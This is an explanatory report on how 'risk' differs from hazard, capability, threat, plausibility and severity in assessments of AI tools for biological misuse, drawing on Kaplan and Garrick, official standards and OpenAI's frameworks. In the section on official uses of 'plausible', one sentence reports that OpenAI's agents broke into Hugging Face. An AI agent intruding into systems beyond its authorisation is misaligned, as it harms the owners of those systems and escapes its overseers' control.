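# What "risk" means when AI tools are assessed for biological misuse

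## What is risk, and how does it differ from hazard, capability and threat?

Biologists now work with two kinds of AI model. Biological AI tools learn from biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein structures, and predict or design biological properties. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn mainly from text and can answer questions in many fields, including biology. Both speed up legitimate research, but people might also misuse them, that is, use them deliberately to cause harm. Governments, companies and research institutes therefore assess both kinds for misuse. These efforts are often described in terms of "risk". According to Walsh's *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024), President Biden ordered a study in 2023 of how AI could increase "biosecurity risks", and at least one rating scheme for biological tools, the Global Risk Index, has the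 word in its title. Assessments that use the word often measure something narrower than risk.

An invented model that designs proteins can illustrate the differences. A user states what the protein should do, and the model proposes sequences. Its developers report that three in ten proposals work when a laboratory makes them. This is a *capability*, what the tool can do under stated conditions. A toxicologist points out that some proteins of the kind it designs are poisonous, so the tool could contribute to injuries. The toxicologist has identified a *hazard*, a source of potential harm, whatever the chance that harm follows. An intelligence analyst knows of a group that wants to injure people and has a trained biologist. The group is a *threat*. The first statement about *risk* comes when someone estimates how many more deaths a year to expect with the tool in circulation than without it.

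The risk estimate depends on the other three descriptions, and also on whether the group would choose this tool, whether it would complete the laboratory work, and what it could have done with older methods. One of the four can change while another stays the same. If the developers put the same model behind an identity check, its capability stays at three in ten, but the risk may fall substantially.

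### From hazard to risk

The standard account of how risk differs from hazard comes from engineers who analyzed nuclear plants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, used the ocean as an example. It is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a liner. They wrote the relation as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards. The equation is more an illustration than a calculation, but it implies that more safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes, though never zero. Awareness is also a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger from it.

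Laboratory biosafety makes the same distinction. In the glossary of WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual* (2020), the hazard is the biological agent, and it becomes a risk only once the likelihood and consequences of its causing harm are taken into account. An AI model is further removed from physical harm than a biological agent is. An explainer from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, points out that AI-enabled designs are digital predictions and do no physical harm until someone produces them. It is still reasonable to call a model a hazard, as long as one remembers that it can lead to injury only through people and laboratories.

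Some of the confusion may come from language. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, notes in its entry *risk* (2013) that the French *risque* also denotes the potential source of harm, for which English has the separate word "hazard". English speakers often confuse the two as well.

### Risk as a set of triplets

To make the idea quantitative, Kaplan and Garrick replaced "what is the risk?" with three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*; the second attaches a probability, *p*, and the third a measure of damage, *x*. The risk is the whole list:

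R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

In a footnote they defined hazard as H = {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}, which is their list for risk without the probabilities. An assessment of an AI tool that lists only what the tool could help someone do and how bad each outcome would be therefore describes a hazard in this sense, even if its title calls it a risk assessment.

People often define risk as probability multiplied by consequence. Kaplan and Garrick found this definition misleading and preferred "probability *and* consequence". The example below illustrates their reason with invented numbers for two tools, each with two possible outcomes in a year.

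| | Chance of 10 deaths | Chance of 1,000 deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 9% | 0.01% | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 |
| Tool B | 1% | 0.09% | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 |

Multiplying each outcome's probability by its damage and adding the results gives the two tools the same expected value. Yet tool B is nine times as likely to cause the disaster, and a health ministry would prepare for it quite differently. The triplets preserve this difference. They can also be used to draw a risk curve, which plots for each level of damage the probability of suffering at least that much. The expected value is only the mean of that curve. The two tools' curves cross, with A higher at small losses and B higher at large ones, so neither risk is simply bigger. Choosing a utility function, a rule for how much worse each further death makes matters, would force a ranking, but Kaplan and Garrick warned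 that this loses a great deal of information. Anyone with the triplets can compute the expected value, which TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* treats as a special case, but the triplets can't be recovered from the expected value.

Kaplan and Garrick made two refinements that matter for a subject with so little data. First, because no list of scenarios is complete, they added a final category, "other", for those the analysts failed to imagine, and gave it a probability like the rest. Second, because analysts may not know how often a scenario would occur, they replaced the single number pᵢ with a probability distribution over possible frequencies. The single risk curve then becomes a family of curves, which are far apart where knowledge is poor.

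Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a measure of a state of knowledge. In their example, a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox would have said that reaching in was not risky. Two assessors with different information can therefore report different risks for the same AI tool without either making a mistake. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that where data are insufficient, there is nothing else one can do but use probability. *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* cites Stirling's opposing argument from 2007 that risk assessment without strong knowledge of probabilities and outcomes is irrational and potentially misleading. Much of the dispute over AI and biology repeats this disagreement. The distribution over frequencies partly answers Stirling's objection because it lets analysts show how much they don't know, but only if the people who use the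 analysis look at the spread as well as the middle.

### The official definitions

Most official bodies define risk by something close to the last two parts of the triplet, probability and damage. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, does so for people who write product safety standards, and *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act uses almost the same words. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also defines risk this way in *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening part of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which is now under revision. The exception is ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, a guide for organizations of all kinds.

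| Document | What "risk" means | What kind of effect counts |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, Guide 51 | "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm" | Harm to health, property or the environment |
| EU AI Act (European Commission) | The same, but for one added "an" | Harm |
| WHO, biosafety manual | The probability that a hazard will cause harm, combined with how severe the harm could be | Harm to humans or animals |
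| NIST, AI framework | A composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences | Good, bad or both |
| ISO, ISO 31000 | "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | Good, bad or both |

ISO 31000 differs from the other four definitions in three ways. It counts unexpected good outcomes as risks, as well as bad ones. It defines risk in terms of objectives, which are normally the organization's own because the guide deals with risks that organizations face, so deaths among outsiders count only if the organization aims to avoid them. It also leaves probability out of the definition, mentioning likelihood and consequences only in a note about how people usually express risk. NIST's definition falls between ISO's and the others. It adapted the idea of positive effects from ISO but kept probability and magnitude at the center, and for negative impacts it makes risk a function of the harm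 and its likelihood. For biological misuse, ISO's wording is the least helpful of the five, because a company could follow it faithfully and produce a risk register that lists only threats to its own reputation.

None of these definitions specifies how to combine the two parts. A "combination" need not be a product, so an assessor who multiplies them is making a choice that the texts leave open. Nor do they explicitly require a list of scenarios, which is the part of Kaplan and Garrick's scheme that stops people from talking about the risk of a tool in general.

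Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk by probability and severity, but it defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act's gravest category of risk therefore depends on how a model compares with other models, probably because regulators can test for a capability before anyone has been hurt. The term "systemic risk" does not imply that anyone has estimated a probability. On a plain reading, the category also excludes a model that only designs proteins, since the Act reserves the term "general-purpose" for models of significant generality.

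The meaning of "misuse" also varies. In product safety, Guide 51 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behavior. Its examples of users are the elderly, children and people with disabilities. A person who studies a tool in order to kill with it poses a different problem, which safety standards of this sort were not mainly written to address.

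Even in ordinary product safety, assessors sometimes rely on proxies for risk. The *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, defines risk as a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. It notes that some regulators use the likelihood of non-compliance in place of the likelihood of harm. This is defensible if non-compliance and injuries tend to occur together, which needs to be checked.

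### Threats, biosafety and biosecurity

Laboratories distinguish biosafety from biosecurity. WHO defines biosafety as the practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. Biosecurity is the protection of materials, equipment, skills and data against unauthorized access, loss, theft, misuse or deliberate release. An AI tool could affect both, but most of the vocabulary for misuse comes from biosecurity.

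Biosecurity adds the word *threat* to the list. In the risk assessment template in WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance*, the assessor identifies hazards, threats and vulnerabilities (weaknesses that a threat could exploit). A threat in this sense is a person or group with both the intent and the ability to do harm. A skilled virologist with no wish to hurt anyone is not a threat, and neither is someone who wants to do harm but lacks basic laboratory skills. Security agencies commonly build their risk formulas from threat, vulnerability and consequence, so those formulas have a term that covers intent, which Guide 51 lacks.

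An AI tool mainly affects people's ability to cause harm, but it may also affect their intent. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Sandbrink, then a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, argues that chatbots could make biological weapons *seem* more accessible and so encourage attempts. He notes that al-Qaeda began to pursue such weapons seriously only after US officials had spoken publicly about the danger. If he is right, a tool that helped nobody in the laboratory could still increase the number of people who try. One case is weak evidence for a general rule, but this possible effect on intent is why a test of ability alone cannot determine the size of a threat.

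### Residual risk, marginal risk and uplift

An assessor who says that a tool's risk is high should also say compared with what. One common comparison is between the tool with its safeguards and the tool without them. *Inherent risk* is the risk before any protective measures, and *residual risk* is what remains after them. Laboratories already record both. ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* describes a table with columns for the procedure, the initial risk, the control measure and the residual risk. For an AI model, the measures might be training to refuse certain requests, or checks on who may have an account. A model that anyone can download and alter may lose these safeguards, so the residual risk of a hosted service is a poor guide to the residual risk of the same model released openly.

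The other comparison, between the world with the tool and the world without it, gives the *marginal risk*. This can be small even where the total risk is large because, as CSET stresses, biological harm is already possible without AI, even for non-experts. The two comparisons are easy to confuse. A developer who shows that safeguards removed most of the inherent risk has not shown how much the product adds to what search engines and textbooks already allow.

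Walsh, at Johns Hopkins University, offered a formula for the second comparison, though he used neither the term "marginal risk" nor "uplift". He defines biosecurity risk as "a complex scenario in which a biological organism is intentionally used to cause harm". This breaks with the official definitions twice over. Accidents drop out, and the risk is now the scenario itself, which the others would treat as one ingredient. But a scenario by itself is neither high nor low, so Walsh borrows Kaplan and Garrick's triplet and gives every scenario a twin in which the attacker also has AI:

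- without AI: (Sᵢ, Pᵢ, Cᵢ)
- with AI: (Sₐᵢ, Pₐᵢ, Cₐᵢ)

S is the scenario, P its probability and C its consequence. AI increases the risk if P or C is higher in the twin, provided that the other term does not fall by more than the first has risen. Judging whether a probability has fallen by "more" than a death toll has risen requires a common scale. The obvious one is the product, so the test becomes Pₐᵢ × Cₐᵢ > Pᵢ × Cᵢ. This reintroduces the multiplication that Kaplan and Garrick wanted to keep out. It probably does little harm when a scenario is compared with its own twin, since the two tend to be similar, and more if someone adds up the results over a whole list.

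Walsh divides each scenario into six steps, from forming the intent to releasing an agent. If every step must succeed, P is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. A tool that raises one step's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 then multiplies P by 1.8. If a step's probability is already 0.9, a tool that helps with it can multiply P by at most about 1.11, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Walsh uses his own rough ratings instead of this arithmetic, and presents them as one person's judgment, but he similarly concludes that help with the hard steps deserves more concern than help with the easy ones.

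*Uplift* is how much better a person performs with an AI tool than with other available resources. Walsh imagines a lone actor with limited time looking for a certain piece of information, first with a search engine and then with a search engine and a chatbot that lacks safeguards. He thinks it reasonable to assume that the chatbot helps, but admits that a risk manager cannot tell whether the increase matters without knowing its size. Choosing a fair comparison is also hard. Walsh cites a machine-learning method that gave a nearly 29-fold improvement over a traditional one in a biological engineering task. The method took more than a year to develop, and its developers did not check how much the traditional approach could have achieved in that time. The variant that did best on this task did worst on a second, very similar one.

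Uplift is how much a tool improves people's performance, while marginal risk is how much it adds to the risk of harm. A tool may give thousands of vaccine researchers a large uplift and add almost no risk if nobody with bad intentions can get it. A modest uplift may matter if many people intend harm and only one difficult step prevents them from causing it.

Walsh explains well what marginal risk would be but does not estimate it, and he doubts that anyone can fill in his formula with numbers. The data do not exist, so the probabilities rest on expert judgment, and he expected experiments to cover few scenarios and to fall behind the technology. P and C also depend on each other, because a more severe disease may be harder to obtain and may provoke a stronger public health response, which lowers the toll. The consequence also depends on human behavior that he calls unknowable. Testing directly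 whether AI can help make more dangerous pathogens would mean making them, and he argues that nobody should do that merely to inform a risk analysis. He recommends relative, qualitative levels of concern, based on a 2018 framework from the US National Academies, but concedes that such ratings would not necessarily show whether absolute risk had changed.

### Two kinds of tool, two kinds of change

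Biological AI tools and general-purpose models can alter different parts of the triplets. Sandbrink calls the first group "biological design tools" and takes large language models as the main example of the second. He argues that language models chiefly widen access. By explaining technical matters and helping to troubleshoot experiments, they raise the abilities of actors across the whole range, but add little to what the most capable could already achieve. Design tools expand what sophisticated actors can do, and so raise the ceiling on the harm that misuse could cause. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, wider access raises the probabilities of scenarios already on the list, while a higher ceiling adds new, more damaging scenarios to the bottom of it.

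Sandbrink distinguished language models from design tools by their training data and output, not their architecture. He counted a language model trained on genetic sequences as a design tool because it outputs sequences. He did not expect the division to last. Language models that run experiments autonomously might also raise the ceiling, and the two kinds of tool combined could put the higher ceiling within many people's reach. He illustrated this with curves of capability across the world's actors, which he labeled a schematic. The curves include no measurements and no probability that anyone attacks. His article uses the term "risk profiles" for comparisons of what this report calls capability and access.

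Walsh disputes the claim that AI could raise the ceiling on harm. He wrote in early 2024 that the claim remained largely unproven, and he saw no reason to think AI would produce a design that enough rounds of traditional engineering could not also reach. He therefore advised treating the consequences as equal with and without AI, and comparing only the probabilities. This seems right in principle and simplifies the comparison, but it obscures how long "enough" rounds might take. If a state program would need fifty years to reach a design by the traditional route, that design is within today's ceiling only in theory, and a tool that cut the fifty years to one would in practice have raised the ceiling. It matters little whether an assessor counts such a change under probability or consequence, but an assessor who has fixed the consequences in advance must take care not to leave it out.

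## How do plausibility, likelihood and severity differ?

Walsh advises assessors to hold the consequences constant and compare only the probabilities, which requires them to keep the two apart. In practice, they often judge plausibility before either. Someone describes how a tool could lead to a disaster, the description sounds credible, and the discussion continues as if the disaster were probable.

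Plausibility, likelihood and severity answer different questions about a scenario:

- Plausibility: does a credible causal path lead from the tool to the harm?
- Likelihood: how probable is the event, over a stated period and under stated conditions?
- Severity: if the event happens, how much harm does it do, in deaths, money or another stated unit?

Plausibility can be judged with a yes or no, but likelihood must be given as a number between 0 and 1, or at least a range, and severity as an amount. In Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, likelihood is *p* and severity is *x*, and a scenario must be plausible before it goes on the list.

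A scenario can rate high on plausibility, likelihood or severity and low on the other two. If a student asks a chatbot how to make a roommate's milk go sour, every step is credible, but hardly anyone will bother, and the only harm is spoiled milk. Nothing could be more severe than an AI-designed disease that kills everyone on earth within a week, but nobody can describe a credible path to it, and its probability is presumably tiny.

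Likelihood is harder to separate from plausibility, because it has to be the likelihood that the tool causes the harm, which can be far lower than the likelihood that the harm occurs. For example, a mild outbreak of food poisoning somewhere in a large country this month is almost certain, but the idea that a protein-design model caused it is not credible, since undercooked chicken is a sufficient explanation. If no path leads from the tool to the harm, the probability that the tool causes the harm is zero. An event that the tool probably will cause can therefore seem implausible only to people who have failed to think of the path.

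Emergency planners routinely deal with risks that combine high severity with low likelihood, or the reverse. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) arranges the emergencies that might affect one English county on a grid of likelihood and impact. Two of them are in the highest band for impact and the lowest for likelihood, which means a chance below 0.2%. An international terrorist attack with strategic implications has a chance above 25% but the lowest impact, presumably because the planners mean an attack elsewhere that would have little effect on Staffordshire.

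### What official bodies mean by "plausible"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides which dangerous capabilities to test for and when to hold back a model. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI decided this after concluding that a coming model might have reached the highest level of cyber capability, so biology was not the reason. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by early October, so version 2, from April 2025, remains in force.

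Under that version OpenAI closely tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: one can identify a causal path by which frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, enables a severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm.
- *Severe*: a plausible threat model, an account of who might do what, ends in severe harm.
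- *Net new*: people could not bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with those actors, using tools that existed without frontier AI, such as those of 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: the harm is immediate, or no feasible measure can put it right.

A footnote sets the threshold for "severe harm" at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, used the same economic threshold but gave the number of people harmed only as "many individuals".

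None of the five criteria covers how probable the harm is. The plausibility criterion is pass/fail, and OpenAI requires only that someone can identify a path. A path that would succeed once in ten attempts and one that would succeed once in ten million therefore both count as plausible. The criterion also overlaps with "severe", since a plausible path must already lead to a severe harm.

A capability has to meet all five criteria, so great severity cannot make up for failing another one, and the list of tracked categories is not a ranking of dangers. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons, for example, in a "research" category below the tracked ones, for capabilities that do not yet meet the criteria. The likely reason is that the risk is hard to measure, not that it is less severe. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development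 outside a classified setting.

After biology passed the filter, OpenAI set two capability levels for it. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI associates High with more likely and more frequent attacks, and Critical with a threat that could kill millions. The division resembles Sandbrink's distinction between wider access and a higher ceiling of harm. However, both levels describe what a model can do, and OpenAI does not quantify the increase in likelihood. OpenAI says it considers the likelihood of severe harm, taking safeguards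 into account, when it decides whether to deploy a model, which is well after the plausibility check.

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, has a much lower threshold. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people and did little economic damage would be severe under this framework but not under the other. OpenAI acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently because only this one has to follow the law. "Foreseeable" is part of a legal standard here, and courts are used to interpreting it. OpenAI also says it estimates both the probability and the severity of biological harm, but the tiers it uses to do this again describe capabilities,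 in nearly the same words as High and Critical.

The British government uses plausibility to choose which version of each danger to assess. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the current edition of the government's list of the gravest dangers to the country, includes events that can take many forms, so officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that this is the worst plausible form of the risk, after officials have discounted highly unlikely variations. The scenario is not a prediction, but government guidance among the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) tells departments that it must be "challenging yet plausible" and based on information such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. The rule is meant to make comparisons fair, since without it one department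 might submit the best case for its risk and another the worst.

Officials score likelihood and impact only after they have written the scenario. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025), which applies a similar method to threats to health, gives each scenario two scores from 1 to 5, one for its chance of occurring within five years and one for its impact on health, health care, the economy and society. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, the likelihood in the national register is the chance that the reasonable worst case itself will occur at least once. Suppose that one type of laboratory-made outbreak has a 10% chance of occurring in five years, and its worst-case version has a 0.5% chance. An assessor who multiplies the worst-case death toll by 10% overstates the expected deaths from that version by a factor of 20.

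The reasonable worst case therefore filters scenarios and makes only a weak claim about their probability. Officials have never quite settled which scenarios to filter out. An earlier edition, Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, excluded "highly implausible" scenarios, while the 2023 methodology discounts "highly unlikely" ones. Cabinet Office's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the entries as "realistic possible manifestations". These phrases have different meanings. Twenty heads in a row from a fair coin is plausible, since everyone can see how it would happen, but its probability is about one in a million. An official would therefore keep it when excluding implausible scenarios but remove it when excluding unlikely ones.

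In the United States, policy on dual-use research relies on the words "reasonably anticipated". Dual-use research is legitimate work whose results people could also use to do harm. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) describes a policy issued by the White House science office in 2024, which requires researchers and their institutions to weigh the risks and benefits of such work and plan how to reduce the risks. The funding agency reviews their assessments and plans. The policy is binding only for federally funded research.

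Whether a project falls under the policy depends partly on whether its results are "reasonably anticipated", which the policy defines to mean that people with relevant expertise would see a non-trivial likelihood of them. These experts need not be confident of a result, but one that is technically possible and highly unlikely does not count. The phrase therefore makes an explicit, though weak, claim about probability. Like the "reasonable person" standard in the courts, it is a standard that people have to apply case by case, and a laboratory that ignores it can lose its funding.

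The probability, however, concerns what the research will produce. On misuse, the policy requires only that someone *could* misapply the product. An experiment can therefore meet the standard because it will very probably work, even if nobody wants to do harm with it. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the policy, so the wording may change. Anyone who borrows the phrase "reasonably anticipated" to assess AI tools should still say whether it refers to what the tool will do or to somebody misusing it.

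"Plausible" can also describe an AI model's output, and this use causes confusion. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, brought together more than 50 experts on AI and biology. Its report of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), notes that a model may produce plausible technical text that does not lead to reliable results in a laboratory, where uneven data, local conditions and hands-on knowledge all matter. A convincing set of instructions therefore does not by itself establish a credible path to harm.

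Assessors also need to specify the harmful outcome when they judge whether misuse is plausible. Batalis finds no comprehensive understanding of which specific outcomes count as biological risks, although people often cite biological risk as a reason to worry about AI. Two assessors may disagree about whether misuse of a tool is plausible because one is thinking of a single poisoning and the other of a pandemic.

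### Why a detailed story seems more probable than it is

People who want to show that a path is credible will naturally describe it in detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how detail affects people's estimates. They questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

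The longer story thus seemed more than three times as probable, although it cannot be more probable at all. Every future that contains both events also contains the suspension, and the superpowers might have broken off relations for some other reason. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe. Those who read only about the suspension had to think of a reason themselves, and perhaps many did not. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. But the added detail raised the estimates, even though an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

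Some psychologists, including Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer, have argued that people in experiments of this kind may understand "probable" in an everyday sense close to "plausible", and so give a sensible answer to a different question. This is a fair point about experiments in which students rank descriptions of a stranger, but it is less convincing for professional forecasters who answered in percentages. Even if it is correct, it leaves a problem for anyone who assesses AI tools, because people asked for a likelihood may give a plausibility instead.

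Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more plausible while making it less likely. One scenario for AI misuse is "Someone uses a design tool to cause an outbreak next year." A more detailed version is "A dismissed researcher joins an extremist group, persuades its leader to pay for a design tool, and causes an outbreak next year." The second includes a motive and a source of money, but it must be less probable because it describes only one of the ways the first could happen.

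Simple arithmetic shows how quickly the probability falls. Suppose that a scenario has five steps, that all must succeed, and that each has a probability of 0.7 whatever happens at the others. The chance of completing them is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

Each of the five steps is more likely to succeed than to fail, so a reader who follows the story will find each one plausible. But the chance that all five succeed is about one in six, and with ten such steps it would be under 3%.

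This argument is popular with people who think that fears of AI-enabled attacks are overblown, and it needs two corrections before anyone relies on it. The steps may be correlated. A group with a skilled biologist and plenty of money will probably do well at everything, and a group without them will probably do badly at everything. Suppose that half of all groups succeed at each step with a probability of 0.9 and the other half with a probability of 0.5. The average at each step is still 0.7, but the chance that a randomly chosen group completes all five becomes

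½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.31

This is nearly twice the earlier figure, although the average for every step is the same. In the extreme case, where 70% of groups succeed at every step and the rest at none, the answer is 0.7. Correlation can also lower the answer, possibly below 0.17, for instance if money spent on one step is no longer available for the next. Walsh's conditional probabilities allow for correlation in either direction. Using the average for all groups at every step is a mistake because the groups that reach the fifth step are mostly the capable ones.

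The estimate also needs correcting when several paths lead to the same harm. If three independent paths each have a probability of 0.17, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83³, or about 0.43. Paths are seldom independent, though. If the three share four of their five steps, and each step has a 0.7 chance of success, the chance that at least one path works is 0.7⁴ × (1 − 0.3³), or about 0.23, because all three fail whenever a shared step fails. An assessor who counts ways to cause a harm should therefore check whether the paths really differ or share most of their steps.

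People can also retry failed steps. Batalis draws the route to biological harm as a line but notes that in practice the steps may repeat, run backward or come in another order, since research normally involves fixing what went wrong. If a group can make two independent attempts at each of the five steps, and each attempt has a 0.7 probability of success, the probability of completing a given step rises to 0.91 and the probability of completing all five rises to about 0.62. Having the time and money for more tries may matter more than skill on the first attempt.

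Adding detail to a story about misuse can only lower that story's probability. The harm itself is a broader event that could happen in several ways, and each additional path raises its probability. An assessor should therefore estimate the probability of the harm, and use detailed stories to find paths to it that they might otherwise miss. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category guards against underestimating that probability by assuming that the stories already told are the only ones.

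### How bad would it be?

Severity is a property of a scenario rather than of a tool, although people often describe tools as having "catastrophic potential". The same protein-design model might contribute to the poisoning of one person or to something much worse, and in either case the toll would depend on who was exposed, how soon doctors recognized the problem and what treatment they had. Misuse of two tools with identical capabilities may therefore differ greatly in severity, as may misuse of one tool in two countries.

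The severity of even a single scenario is a distribution over possible outcomes, because an outbreak may stop after a few cases or spread widely, and nobody can say beforehand which will happen. Three common ways of reducing that distribution to one number can give completely conflicting results. In the invented example below, each scenario has already happened and only its death toll is uncertain. "Catastrophe" means at least 2,000 deaths, the smallest toll that could count as "thousands" under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

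| Scenario | Possible deaths | Worst case | Mean | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 or 1,500, equally likely | 1,500 | 1,000 | 0% |
| B | 10 (80%) or 3,000 (20%) | 3,000 | 608 | 20% |
| C | 10 (99.9%) or 100,000 (0.1%) | 100,000 | about 110 | 0.1% |

C has the highest worst case, A the highest mean and B the highest chance of catastrophe. These rankings are all valid because they measure different things. A planner can use the worst case to see how much could conceivably be lost. The mean is the average toll if the same event happened many times, so it suits an insurer or a health service that expects many incidents. The chance of passing a threshold matters to a government that can cope with hundreds of deaths but not thousands.

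Each measure has a weakness. The worst case leaves out probability, so an assessor can nearly always make it worse by imagining a more extreme outcome. The mean may depend on a small probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of 100,000 deaths in scenario C were 1% instead of 0.1%, its mean would rise from about 110 to about 1,010, and C would overtake A. Results based on a threshold depend on where it is set. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets it at more than 50 deaths, which scenario A is certain to reach, while the probabilities for B and C stay at 20% and 0.1%. A then becomes the most worrying scenario, although it was the only one with no chance of catastrophe under the higher threshold.

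The British reasonable worst case is a compromise between these measures. Officials choose an outcome near the bad end of the distribution but exclude the most extreme ones. Where they set the cutoff can matter a great deal. If they exclude the 0.1% outcome in scenario C as a highly unlikely variation, the severity of C drops from 100,000 deaths to 10. The cutoff matters less in smoother distributions, but it may determine the result for epidemics, where a few events may account for most of the deaths.

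The ranking of attacks by severity can also depend on the unit of measurement. An attack that killed four people but closed a country's ports for months would be minor in deaths and enormous in money. OpenAI allows for this by setting two thresholds and counting harm that meets either. The British register assesses impact in seven broad categories. Assessors who use several categories must either decide how many dollars of damage are as bad as a death or report the categories separately. The words "from a single incident" also affect what counts, because ten attacks that killed 40 people each would kill 400 in total without any one of them passing the limit of 50.

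To assess a *tool's* severity, an assessor must combine the scenarios it could contribute to, which makes likelihood relevant again. Suppose that a tool could contribute to A, B and C. If people misused it equally often for each, the mean toll would be about 573 deaths per event. If 98% of the events were of type C, with 1% each for A and B, the mean would be about 124. The worst case would be 100,000 deaths either way, because it does not depend on how often each type occurs. Of the three measures, the worst case is the only one that an assessor can report without estimating any probabilities, which is probably why claims about the severity of tools so often turn out to be about the worst case.

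### Judging plausibility when nobody knows the probabilities

Good probability estimates for AI and biology are scarce. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that many of the most consequential paths remain speculative, and according to one of the background papers for its meeting, experts from different fields disagree about which risks are most likely. An assessor who asks for a credible path is at least asking for something a biologist can check. A biologist can say that a proposed step contradicts what is known about a virus or needs equipment few people own, but has no special insight into whether the annual probability of an attack is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. This is a practical version of Stirling's objection to risk assessment without strong knowledge of the probabilities.

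A company that waited for attacks before estimating how often they occur would be late, because new safeguards take a while to build. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement that accompanied version 2, presents the criteria as a way to decide what to prepare for. A filter may be enough for that purpose, provided that preparing costs fairly little and the harm would be very great.

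A described path also gives a safety team much more to act on than a probability alone would, because it shows where someone could block the path. Batalis matches possible policies to each stage of planning and physical work, for accidents as well as attacks. If every credible path requires buying certain materials, a check on buyers will help against all of them, even if nobody knows which is most probable.

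A plausibility test doesn't rank the scenarios that pass it. If twenty pass and an official has money for three, the official must choose on some other basis. Severity alone is the obvious choice but a bad one, because it ignores likelihood. Suppose that one scenario has a 2% chance of causing 500 deaths and another has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a million. Both are plausible, and ranking by severity puts the second first, even though its expected toll is 1 death, compared with 10 for the first. An institution that ranks plausible scenarios this way will always favor the most extreme one that passes the test, and advocates will soon learn to write such scenarios.

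Grading plausibility as low, medium or high doesn't help much either. If the grades reflect how many difficult steps a path has and how often people manage them, they are rough probabilities, and it would be better to call them that and attach a range. If they reflect how convincing the description is, more detailed scenarios will get higher grades, just as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters gave a higher probability to a detailed scenario than to a broader event that included it.

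One credible path is enough to show that a harm is plausible, but no number of failed attempts to find a path can show that none exists. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is a defensible rule for deciding when to add safeguards, since unnecessary safeguards only cause users some inconvenience. But "we cannot rule it out" is a weaker claim than "we can see how it would happen", and both are much weaker than "it will probably happen", though news reports can easily present the first as the last.

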